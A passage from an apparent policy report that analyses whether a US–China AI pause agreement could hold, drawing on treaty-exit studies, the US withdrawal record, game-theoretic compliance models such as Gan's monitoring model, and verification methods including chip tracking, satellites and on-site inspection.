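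Schmidt measured each state's cooperation with the departing state by counting, for each year, the treaties it ratified that the departing state had already joined. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States already belonged to, so Canada's score towards the United States for that year was four.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how the scores of members and non-members changed after an exit. Schmidt illustrates it with an invented case, in which the figures are the average number of treaties ratified per state:

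| | Before the exit | After the exit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining members | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Non-members | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The change among non-members is probably what would have happened without the exit, so the estimated effect of the exit is the difference between the two changes, or −0.5. For the real data, Schmidt matched each member with non-members that had similar trade, military strength, political systems and past cooperation with the departing state.

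In the seven years starting with the year a state left a treaty, the treaty's other members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with that state, relative to non-members. The reduction was 5.3% one year after the exit and 9.8% after four years. A typical treaty has about 25 members, which together would normally have ratified 368 treaties with the departing state over those seven years. After an exit, they ratified about 339.

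Non-members' behavior changed little after the exit, which counts against the reputation explanation. The by-product explanation is also weakened, because cooperation did not fall before the exit. Schmidt acknowledges that unobserved differences between members and non-members could still have affected the result, but the two groups had followed similar trends until the exit.

The damage from leaving a treaty sometimes spread to other fields. Schmidt put economic and security treaties in one group, because leaving them hurts other members directly, and human rights and environmental treaties in another. Leaving a treaty in either group reduced later cooperation within that group. Only exits from economic and security treaties substantially affected cooperation in the other group, and this spillover was weaker once Schmidt removed treaties that belonged to both groups. Downs and Jones would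 have expected less spillover than Schmidt found.

These reactions were stronger when a major power left, and also when the treaty had at least 20 members or had founded an international organisation. Schmidt's explanation is that such exits attract more attention and draw other members into the dispute.

The study is a less certain guide to AI agreements. Only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The study leaves out treaties between two countries, where it is often unclear which side ended the agreement, and it doesn't capture states that stop complying without announcing it. It also counts every ratification equally, although losing one important agreement could hurt more than losing 29 minor ones. But many of the exits were trivial, and Schmidt thinks including them makes the estimate too low for exits that matter.

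Even if the true loss were twice as large, the departing state would keep more than four fifths of the cooperation it could otherwise expect, so a government that ignored the loss would be ignoring something fairly small.

### How rivals outside the treaty react

Schmidt also looked closely at France's 1966 withdrawal from NATO's agreement on the status of foreign forces. France told American troops to leave, and the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, asked President de Gaulle whether that included the Americans buried in military cemeteries there. President Johnson ordered officials not to retaliate, but senior Americans and West Germans still sought tougher terms from France in the negotiations that followed.

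The Soviet Union, NATO's main rival, reacted very differently. Its ambassador in Paris said that Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Moscow apparently still considered France an acceptable treaty partner, even though the French had just broken with their allies.

NATO members' cooperation with France recovered by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death. That fits Brewster's point that a new government can repair the damage. But a change of leader made little difference across the full set of exits.

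China never belonged to the treaties on missile defence, intermediate-range missiles and observation flights that the United States has left, so those exits should have done little to reduce China's willingness to negotiate. But the United States also left the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement, and China belonged to both.

Schmidt's result gives less reason to expect the rest of the world to punish a state that breaks an AI agreement. If the United States left a two-party deal with China, only China would experience the exit directly, whereas nineteen governments would if the agreement had twenty parties. Adding parties would make an agreement harder to negotiate, but a state that left it would also do more damage to its reputation.

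The comparison with rivals is loose, because Schmidt chose the non-members mostly for their resemblance to the members. An outsider might also keep signing treaties but insist on stricter inspections, which a count of ratifications would not show.

### Leaving international organisations

Studies of withdrawal from international organisations have found a similar mixture of losses. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's chapter *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025) links withdrawal to worse political risk ratings, weaker investor confidence and fewer treaties with other countries. States that withdrew were also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), also by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year.

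That last loss does not apply to the United States or China, because they have permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Investors' reactions could matter more, but the chapter found only limited material losses on average when it looked at economic organisations. States tend to leave organisations where they have little to lose, and they can often get the same benefits elsewhere.

A powerful state can even gain by leaving an agreement or threatening to leave. *Exiting an international organization*, a summary by the same two researchers in Good Authority, reports that about two thirds of withdrawals are attempts to negotiate change, and that half of the countries that withdraw later return. In October 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail and had let Chinese companies send parcels to America cheaply.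 The United States won better terms and cancelled its notice before the waiting period ended. An AI agreement with a long notice period would give the leading power the same opportunity to bargain.

### The US record of exits

The United States has left several major agreements since 2001, under presidents who gave a variety of reasons:

| Agreement | US exit | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Notice in 2001, left in 2002 | It prevented defences against missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states |
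| Iran nuclear deal | 2018 | Its limits were temporary and did not cover Iran's missiles |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Announced in 2018, left in 2019 | Russia had broken it, and China was not bound by it |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 2020 | Russia had broken it |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in 2026 | It was unfair to the US economy |

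All of these agreements except the Iran deal had withdrawal clauses, and the United States used them. The Iran deal was a political commitment without one. The United States reimposed sanctions it had agreed to lift, although UN inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran regarded the renewed sanctions as a breach.

China can therefore learn something from the record about whether Washington would stay in an AI agreement it had come to dislike. It can learn much less about the more dangerous possibility that Washington would secretly cheat while still a member.

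The United States has also left agreements that let others sue it. *Trump Administration Announces Withdrawal from Four International Agreements* (2019) describes two such exits in October 2018, from a friendship treaty with Iran and from a protocol on diplomatic disputes. Each followed a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice. If an AI agreement relied on the court to settle disputes, its most important member could leave after the first case against it.

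The longest list of exits came on 7 January 2026, when President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. It also lists the UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which governments report their imports and exports of major weapons. Voluntary reporting of AI incidents would work in much the same way, so leaving the register is a poor sign for it.

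The figure of 66 bodies overstates how much the United States is withdrawing. Good Authority counts only six of them as formal intergovernmental organisations, and some, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States cannot leave them. Leaving six would still be a lot, because the United States had previously left only 18 such organisations, and never more than two in a year. It is staying in the UN, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. The United States might stay longer in an AI body that gave it similar influence.

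### What the administration says

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) justifies the January exits on grounds of sovereignty, cost and poor results. It says many of the bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". A small agreement with China could avoid the complaints about cost, but it would have more trouble avoiding the objection to global governance if it created an international inspectorate.

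Trump himself has been less consistent about whether law restrains him. He spoke to The New York Times (2026) on the day he signed the memorandum, shortly after US forces captured Venezuela's president. Asked what could limit his power abroad, he named his own morality and said, "I don't need international law." He also said that his administration had to abide by it, depending on how one defined it. He wanted to own Greenland, he said, because ownership brings things "that you can't get from just signing a document".

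The administration has put speed before safety on AI. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (Dodge and Hochberg 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*). The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

These statements support the idea that Washington gives little weight to a reputation for keeping promises, but they do not show indifference to reputation in general. In the same interview, Trump said repeatedly that other countries now respected and feared the United States because of its military. This fits an argument by the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, mentioned by Blandford, that a state that wants to coerce others may cultivate a reputation that conflicts with one for obeying the law. A president who wants to look strong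 might dislike being caught cheating, but he might be proud of leaving a treaty.

### Have other countries pulled back?

It is too early to repeat Schmidt's test on the latest exits, because a seven-year count that began in 2026 would run to the end of 2032. Jedd writes in *US withdrawal from major environmental international organisations weakens its credibility* that Americans are already losing credibility abroad, but gives no measurements. Chatham House's *President Trump may disregard international law* (2026) argues that smaller countries still see international law as the basis of stable relations. Countries with that view could still avoid new agreements with Washington, or sign them because they have no better option.

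Several governments have kept dealing with the United States. In 2025 its NATO allies agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, as Trump had demanded. China agreed to the AI dialogue in September 2026, eight months after the memorandum on the 66 bodies. Russia had been a party to the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, all of which the United States left. Even so, Trump told The New York Times that President Putin would love to extend New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons. Trump said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires," and it expired in February 2026.

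These cases fit Brewster's argument that states keep dealing with a partner they cannot replace. But they don't prove that the United States lost nothing by leaving. The allies depend on American protection, and the others might have offered better terms to a more reliable partner.

Washington has also stayed in agreements after renegotiating them, as it did with the postal union. The first Trump administration replaced the North American trade agreement with a new one instead of just leaving it. The second put tariffs on Canada and Mexico in March 2025 despite the new agreement, then two days later exempted goods that met its rules. The tariffs put at risk a deal that Trump had negotiated himself and called a great success, but the exemption suggests that he saw some value in keeping it.

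### Doubts about China's record

American critics of AI agreements often say that China is the party that would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. They expect the same with AI. China is behind in the most capable models and in chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while secretly speeding up.

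Dodge and Hochberg's article argues against arms control and makes little attempt to weigh China's record as a whole. It supports its claim about trade by citing a study of the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. If Downs and Jones are right, cheating on trade is also weak evidence of how a state will behave in security agreements, where the burdens of complying are different. Dodge and Hochberg compare China with the Soviet Union in Cold War arms control, but Chayes and Chayes found only one clear violation among the many Soviet violations that the United States alleged.

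Cases outside trade provide better evidence. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected China's main legal claims in the South China Sea under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China had ratified the convention but refused to accept the ruling. The United States had done much the same after losing the Nicaragua case thirty years earlier, so neither country has reason to expect the other to obey a court when important security interests are at stake.

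China may have had more to lose than the United States from being seen to break a security agreement. In 2011, Blandford described China's strategy as gaining power while appearing as unthreatening as possible. A breach would undermine that strategy, but only if somebody discovered it.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that American courts and agencies would make US companies obey an AI treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. Courts might make it harder for an American government to cheat quietly, but they offer much less protection against withdrawal, because presidents have taken the United States out of many treaties since the 1930s without asking Congress.

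## Testing whether an agreement holds without reputation

A designer can test whether an agreement would hold without reputation by giving reputation a weight of zero and calculating whether the leading power would still do better by complying. The result depends on a few values, so the calculation also shows which ones the agreement's terms would have to change.

### The condition for compliance

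Suppose the two governments in the prisoner's dilemma choose again in every period. As long as both pause, each gets C per period. If one secretly advances, it gets T per period for the n periods the other takes to find out and respond. Both then race forever, and the government that cheated gets R per period. It also loses Q per period in its other dealings because fewer governments trust it.

Two more numbers describe the government itself:

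- **λ** (lambda) is the weight it gives to the loss of trust, from 0 for none to 1 for full weight.
- **δ** (delta), the discount factor, is what a payoff one period away is worth to it today. At δ = 0.8, a payoff of 10 counts as 8 if it comes next period and as 6.4 if it comes the period after.

Getting C in every period is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A breach is worth T for n periods and R − λQ in every period after that. The government therefore complies if

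C/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) + δⁿ(R − λQ)/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

**δⁿ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R + λQ)**

The left side shrinks as the delay n gets longer, because a distant punishment counts for less. On the right, T − C is the government's gain per period while nobody responds, and T − R + λQ is how far its payoff drops once somebody does.

If T = 5, C = 3, R = 1, Q = 4 and δ = 0.8, the right side is 2/8, or 0.25, for a government that gives reputation its full weight. Since 0.8 to the power of 6.2 is about 0.25, the agreement can hold with a delay of up to 6.2 periods. The longest tolerable delay falls to 4.9 periods at half weight and 3.1 at zero weight. In this example, ignoring reputation halves the time available for finding and answering a breach, but the agreement can still hold if that takes no more than 3.1 periods.

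The length of 3.1 periods in calendar time depends on how patient the government is. If a period is three months, δ = 0.8 means the government values a payoff a year away at only 41% of the same payoff today, and the tolerable delay is about nine months. If a period is a year, the same δ means the government is much more patient, and the tolerable delay is about three years. A government with λ = 0 and δ = 0.5 would tolerate a delay of only one period, so a designer has to estimate both λ and δ.

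Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived the same condition in different notation and without the reputational term. The condition assumes that cooperation never resumes after a breach. This makes the test generous to agreements, because real governments often forgive. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies similar models to labour markets and AI governance, no other response to a breach sustains full cooperation better if the other parties cannot leave the cheat worse off than it would be with no agreement. An agreement that fails the test would need some additional penalty.

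The condition also assumes that the victim will respond, which it will do only if racing is better for it than staying paused while the other side advances, so its R must be higher than its S. The numbers here are invented, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* does not measure the discount factor or the chances of detection in its own applications.

### A leader that expects to win

The leading power has most of the world's AI compute, so it may expect to do well in a race. Suppose its R is 2.5 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. The table shows the longest delay, in periods, at which it would still comply.

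| Payoff from racing (R) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 (the same as C) | 4.9 | 3.1 | 0 |

A leading power that expects to win and ignores its reputation would comply only if the other side could detect and answer a breach within one period. If R is at least as high as C, no system of checks can help, because a government that cheated and was caught immediately would be no worse off than if it had complied. Only concern for its reputation could then hold it to the agreement.

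Better terms for the leading power could help the agreement hold without reputation. If the agreement gave it 4 per period instead of 3, with R still at 2.5, the tolerable delay without reputation would rise from one period to 4.1. Fearon treats the state that loses less without an agreement as the more powerful, and shows that the smaller this loss, the more likely it is that only deals favouring that state can be enforced. But the weaker state may have to give up some of its own share to provide those terms, which makes it more tempted to cheat.

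Whether R is as high as C depends mostly on how dangerous the government thinks a race would be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who both cut corners get 2 per round, while two careful players get 1. Based on these payoffs alone, game theorists would call the game Deadlock, since neither player wants mutual restraint. But the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Two careful players can expect 59 in total, while two who cut corners can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual restraint is therefore better for both once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%.

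Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad losing control of a superintelligent AI would have to be before a pause served a state's own interests. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equal states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, with little doubt that the technology is possible, their formulas give these results:

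- **If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good**, both states race.
- **If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad**, each state pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it does not.
- **If it is more than 8.9 times as bad**, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A clear lead changes the result, which the table above does not capture. In this model, the leader becomes more willing to pause because it would probably win even without cutting corners. The follower becomes less willing because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues find a range of cases in which the leader pauses and the follower races. A strong position therefore raises the leader's C as well as its R, provided that the agreement lets it keep its lead and doesn't make it share its models or hand over chips.

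*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that rational, well-informed states should prefer mutual restraint, because a race to superintelligence would risk war between great powers, loss of control and the destruction of liberal democracy. If governments accepted this argument, they would need little more than assurance that the other side had also stopped. But whether an agreement passes the test depends on what the leading power's government believes, and an administration that thinks the risks are exaggerated will not have the payoffs the argument assumes.

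### When there is no later round

The analysis so far assumes that the victim can punish a breach. But a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit, might give the cheating state a lasting advantage before anyone could respond. That state would then get T = 5 forever instead of C = 3, so it would do better by cheating, however patient it was.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again does not help them, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. They could keep the peace if they had an effective sheriff.

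A state can face a similar problem without a surprise attack if it knows its rival is about to become stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in one period is larger than what the two sides would save by avoiding a fight. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what the two states are fighting over. A patient state would then rather fight now than wait if its rival's chance of winning a war was about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. The rival could promise to be generous later, but once stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

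Patience makes this problem worse. In the repeated game, a government that cares more about the future is less tempted to cheat. But the political scientist Tingley points out that such a government has a stronger reason to fight when power is shifting away from it, because it gives more weight to the later period when it will be weak. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for this reason that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

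A large enough shift could also remove the reputational loss, even for a government that normally cares about it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what would happen if AI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. States hold one another to account because they will have chances to impose consequences later. A state with a decisive advantage might no longer need anything from the others, so Q would be close to zero whatever the value of λ.

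It is far from clear that AI can provide such an advantage. Patell and Guest note that the state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to an acceptable level. They also think that rivals might expect any advantage to be temporary. Fearon thinks that the advantages of striking first usually reduce the number of acceptable deals without eliminating all of them. He observes that even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about these advantages, they did not conclude that one side would always want to attack.

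In Fearon's argument, the stronger state also has a reason for restraint unrelated to reputation. A rising state may limit its new strength, or transfer some of it, so that its rivals do not attack first. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. A leading power that feared sabotage or an attack on its data centres might accept a pause for the same reason.

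If a breakout could be decisive, the test has to use the chance of stopping it in time. Call this chance q. A government that cheats gets R if the other side stops it and T if not, so it complies if

**q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)**

This is the same fraction as in the repeated game with λ at zero, but here it is the minimum chance of being caught. With T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, the other side needs a 50% chance of stopping the breakout in time. If R is 2.5, it needs an 80% chance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on controls built into AI chips, likewise argues that the most stable agreement would give the first state to cheat the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race, which corresponds to the lowest T.

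### An agreement game with one round

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this kind of test into a full model. The author, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a leader and a follower that is six months behind. They are in a 36-month pause, during which both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. At a review date they play one round:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
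2. If it accepts, each country pays for its share of the monitoring.
3. Each country decides whether to pause or secretly advance.
4. If only one advances and the monitoring exposes it in time, the other can restart its own programme.

The result is then final. There are no later dealings in which anyone could remember a breach, so neither player has a reputation at stake. The payoffs use the same letters as before:

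| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| T: advance, and the other never answers | 3.2 |
| C: both pause | 2.5 |
| R: both race | 1.0 |
| S: stay paused while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan calculates these payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and advancing subtracts 0.8. If both pause, for example, each country has a 90% chance of surviving with half of the control, so C is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

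By the fraction above, the chance of catching a breach in time has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At that level, a country that cheats has a 68% chance of getting 3.2 and a 32% chance of getting 1.0, which averages 2.5, the same as it would get for certain by complying. A 32% chance of detection is enough here because the gain from succeeding (0.7) is less than half the loss from being caught (1.5).

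The amount of monitoring needed to deter a breach depends on the response window, which is how long others have to respond after a breakout starts before it is too late. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times per month it would expose a breach in progress. For a 12-month window, the minimum rate that deters a breach (the deterrence floor) is 0.032 per month, or an average wait of 31 months for a detection. Halving the window doubles the floor.

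Participation also sets a ceiling on the monitoring rate. Each country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with a race, and will not spend more than that on monitoring. A rate of 1 finding per month would cost each country 27, so the highest rate they will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. The floor reaches this ceiling when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth.

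Monitoring that is enough to deter breaches can still leave the other side exposed if one happens. At the floor, a government that cheated anyway, because it misjudged the payoffs or cared more about winning than the model assumes, would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring they would pay for gives slightly less than an even chance of catching a breach in time.

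The required chance of detection is also sensitive to T. If a breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, the required chance would be 50%, the critical window would rise to about 12.5 months, and the agreement would fail from the first day.

### Why the window gets shorter

In Gan's main example, a follower that began secretly advancing at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag. About 81% of its early progress comes from learning what the leader already knows. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn from the leader, so the follower has to rely on its own research, which is slow.

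However, the number of chips keeps growing during the pause, and in the model compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later begins from the same level of AI but has more chips for research, so it reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. This leaves less time to respond, even though the gap between the two countries' AI models is the same.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for it |
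|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race pays 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The last review date at which the agreement can hold is month 18.9, far short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the inputs:

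- **Half the monitoring cost:** month 31.8, after which the pause is due to end before a breakout could succeed.
- **Double the monitoring cost:** never, because the critical window becomes 13.8 months and the follower needs only 12.
- **Two months to restart after a finding:** month 10.9.
- **Compute doubling every three months:** month 10.9.
- **A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research:** month 25.5, because the pause becomes safer and therefore worth more.

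In this model, cheap monitoring matters more than a large lead, so the choice of inspection methods is central to any long agreement. Limiting new chips during the pause would also help, because growth in the number of chips shortens the window.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

The leader has less time when the follower is closer to it. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could begin at the baseline cost, but at half that cost the critical window is about 3.4 months, so an agreement could at least start.

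When two countries have equal AI, a breakout immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so whether the agreement can hold depends on how large a lead would be decisive. The agreement could never hold if a lead of six months of full-speed progress were enough, but it could hold until month 12.4 if the lead had to be 12 months.

The gap between the United States and China may be smaller than Gan's main example implies. In that example, the follower does as much independent research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Epoch AI's estimates of where the world's AI chips have gone put China's total at about 14% of the American total. In Gan's variants, a follower with the equivalent of 7% could support an agreement until month 8.0, and one with 18% only until month 2.5. The comparison is rough because these variants also assume that the follower learns less from the leader, but it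 suggests that 18.9 months is optimistic for these two countries.

Unequal prospects in a race also shorten the agreement. If the leader would end up with 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the last date falls to month 10.8, and at 60% it falls to month 2.9. This is because the follower gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat. The leader's larger share raises what it gets from racing, but also what it gets from a pause that preserves its position.

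### What the dates depend on

The payoffs in Gan's example are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The results depend especially on the level of danger. In the scenario behind the model, a race would end in catastrophe 80% of the time. If governments believed that, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart in response to a breach, so its threat to restart would not be credible until after 6.1 months of safety research. The agreement could then hold until month 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, the pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

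The model also simplifies how a breach would unfold:

- **A finding is always true and public.** In practice, inspectors may raise false alarms or be unable to reveal their evidence.
- **Monitoring costs only money and staff.** A government may worry more about what inspectors would learn about its weapons or its best models.
- **A state that starts to cheat cannot stop.** A real one might back down when challenged.
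- **The follower wins something decisive by drawing level.** In the model's own simulation, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms top human experts. Drawing level matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.
- **Both countries expect the other to comply.** Even when the agreement can hold, racing is also a stable outcome, so two governments that expect the worst of each other can still end up there.

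Repeated reviews could make cooperation easier than in a single round, because each side would have more future benefits to lose.

The most important assumption for judging a leading power is how long others have to respond if it breaks out. Gan calculates how long the follower would take to catch up, but assumes that others can respond to a breakout by the leader at any point in its first 12 months, however many chips the leader has by then. If the leader's growing compute shortens this window too, and a breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The date does not change if the leader would need the full 18 months of progress that the model allows for reaching AI above the level of top experts. Because the US leads in chips, China would have to plan for the shorter window.

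## Choosing verification that is fast enough and acceptable

Verification has to expose a breach while the other side can still respond. If the leading power does not mind being called a cheat, proof that arrives two years late is almost useless. If the other side has 12 months to respond and needs two months to restart its paused AI programme, the evidence has to arrive within ten months.

Secret intelligence may be enough for a government that only wants to know when to restart its own programme, because it doesn't have to convince anyone else. To shame another government, it would need evidence it could publish.

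No single method has to be perfect. With the payoffs used earlier, a 50% chance of stopping a breakout in time was enough to deter one, or 80% if the leading power expected to do well in a race. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of exposing a breach in time would together have a 66% chance, and six would have 88%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. But methods can also fail together, as inspectors and chip monitors would at a site that nobody knows about.

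Nobody has yet used the main methods together under an AI agreement, so the speeds below are estimates based on how each one works.

| Method | What it shows | How fast | What it exposes | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The chips and data centres a state admits to having | At signing, then at each update | Locations and capacity | Ready |
| Supply-chain tracking | Where new chips go | Weeks to months | Orders and customers | Partly ready |
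| Satellites and power monitoring | Large sites | Possibly during construction | Little from satellites, more from power records | Ready for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Whether a site matches its declaration | Hours to days after a request | Layout, security and nearby secrets | Ready |
| Checks on computing | Whether chips do only the declared work | Potentially days | Models, data and code, unless shielded | Years away |
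| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and plans | Unpredictable | Whatever else staff know | Ready, but of unknown reliability |
| National intelligence | Potentially any of the above | Unpredictable | Whatever the agency can find | In use |

### Counting chips and data centres

Declarations come first because they give inspectors a list to check. Outsiders can already check part of such a list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15%, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is still a large gap, because 100,000 chips may be enough to train a frontier model.

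A government that fears an attack may hesitate to hand over a list of its data centres, because an attacker could use it to choose targets. Barnett suggests that the United States and China could start by telling each other where their major sites are, before they agree on any limit.

New chips are easier to track than chips that companies have already sold. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could count nearly all new AI chips and track them to declared data centres. They would need the same access to China's chip factories, even though these still produce comparatively little.

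Chips could also help prove their location. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and puts a software version of this one in the near-term group. The estimated cost is under $1 million over several years.

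### Finding large sites from outside

Satellites can search for data centres without the other state's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The main clue is the cooling plant, which at this size looks too big for the building it serves. The clue disappears as sites get smaller:

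| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | Known data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | An unusually large cooling plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, built a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the true limit could be well under 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also do better than one researcher with public images.

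These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Huawei's Horinger data centre, at 81,000, would fall within that range.

Whether a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents matters depends on the agreement's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in three days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁷ in eight years. Satellites would therefore be a good safeguard for the highest limit but a poor one for the lowest. However, the highest limit also permits the most capable models, so raising the limit to make cheating easier to detect may allow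 the systems the agreement was supposed to prevent.

If a government or power company shares its electricity records, they can support satellite images. Data centres draw a lot of power day and night, but so do some factories and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. Ansari found no published estimate of how often analysts monitoring power use would mistake other computing for AI training. False alarms weaken an agreement because a government that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply.

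### Inspecting sites and checking the computing

Inspectors can count chips, compare a site with its declaration and confirm that switched-off chips stay off, all without new technology. They can also arrive quickly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which can start within 12 hours of notice and cannot be refused by the state. Under START I, inspectors stayed at some sites around the clock and searched every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

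Inspections last only as long as the host allows them. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. Russia and the United States both said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but each found it harder to confirm that the other was doing so.

AI data centres on military bases would be the hardest to inspect, because inspectors might see other secrets there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests keeping AI data centres separate from military bases and rates this as highly feasible within one to two years, though a military that already relied on its own AI clusters might disagree.

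A visit also reveals little about what the chips are computing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device to check this without showing inspectors the data:

1. The device sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. It turns everything that passes into hashes, which are short codes that change if the data changes.
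2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator can see exactly what they receive. The operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which can repeat the computation and check that the declaration was true.

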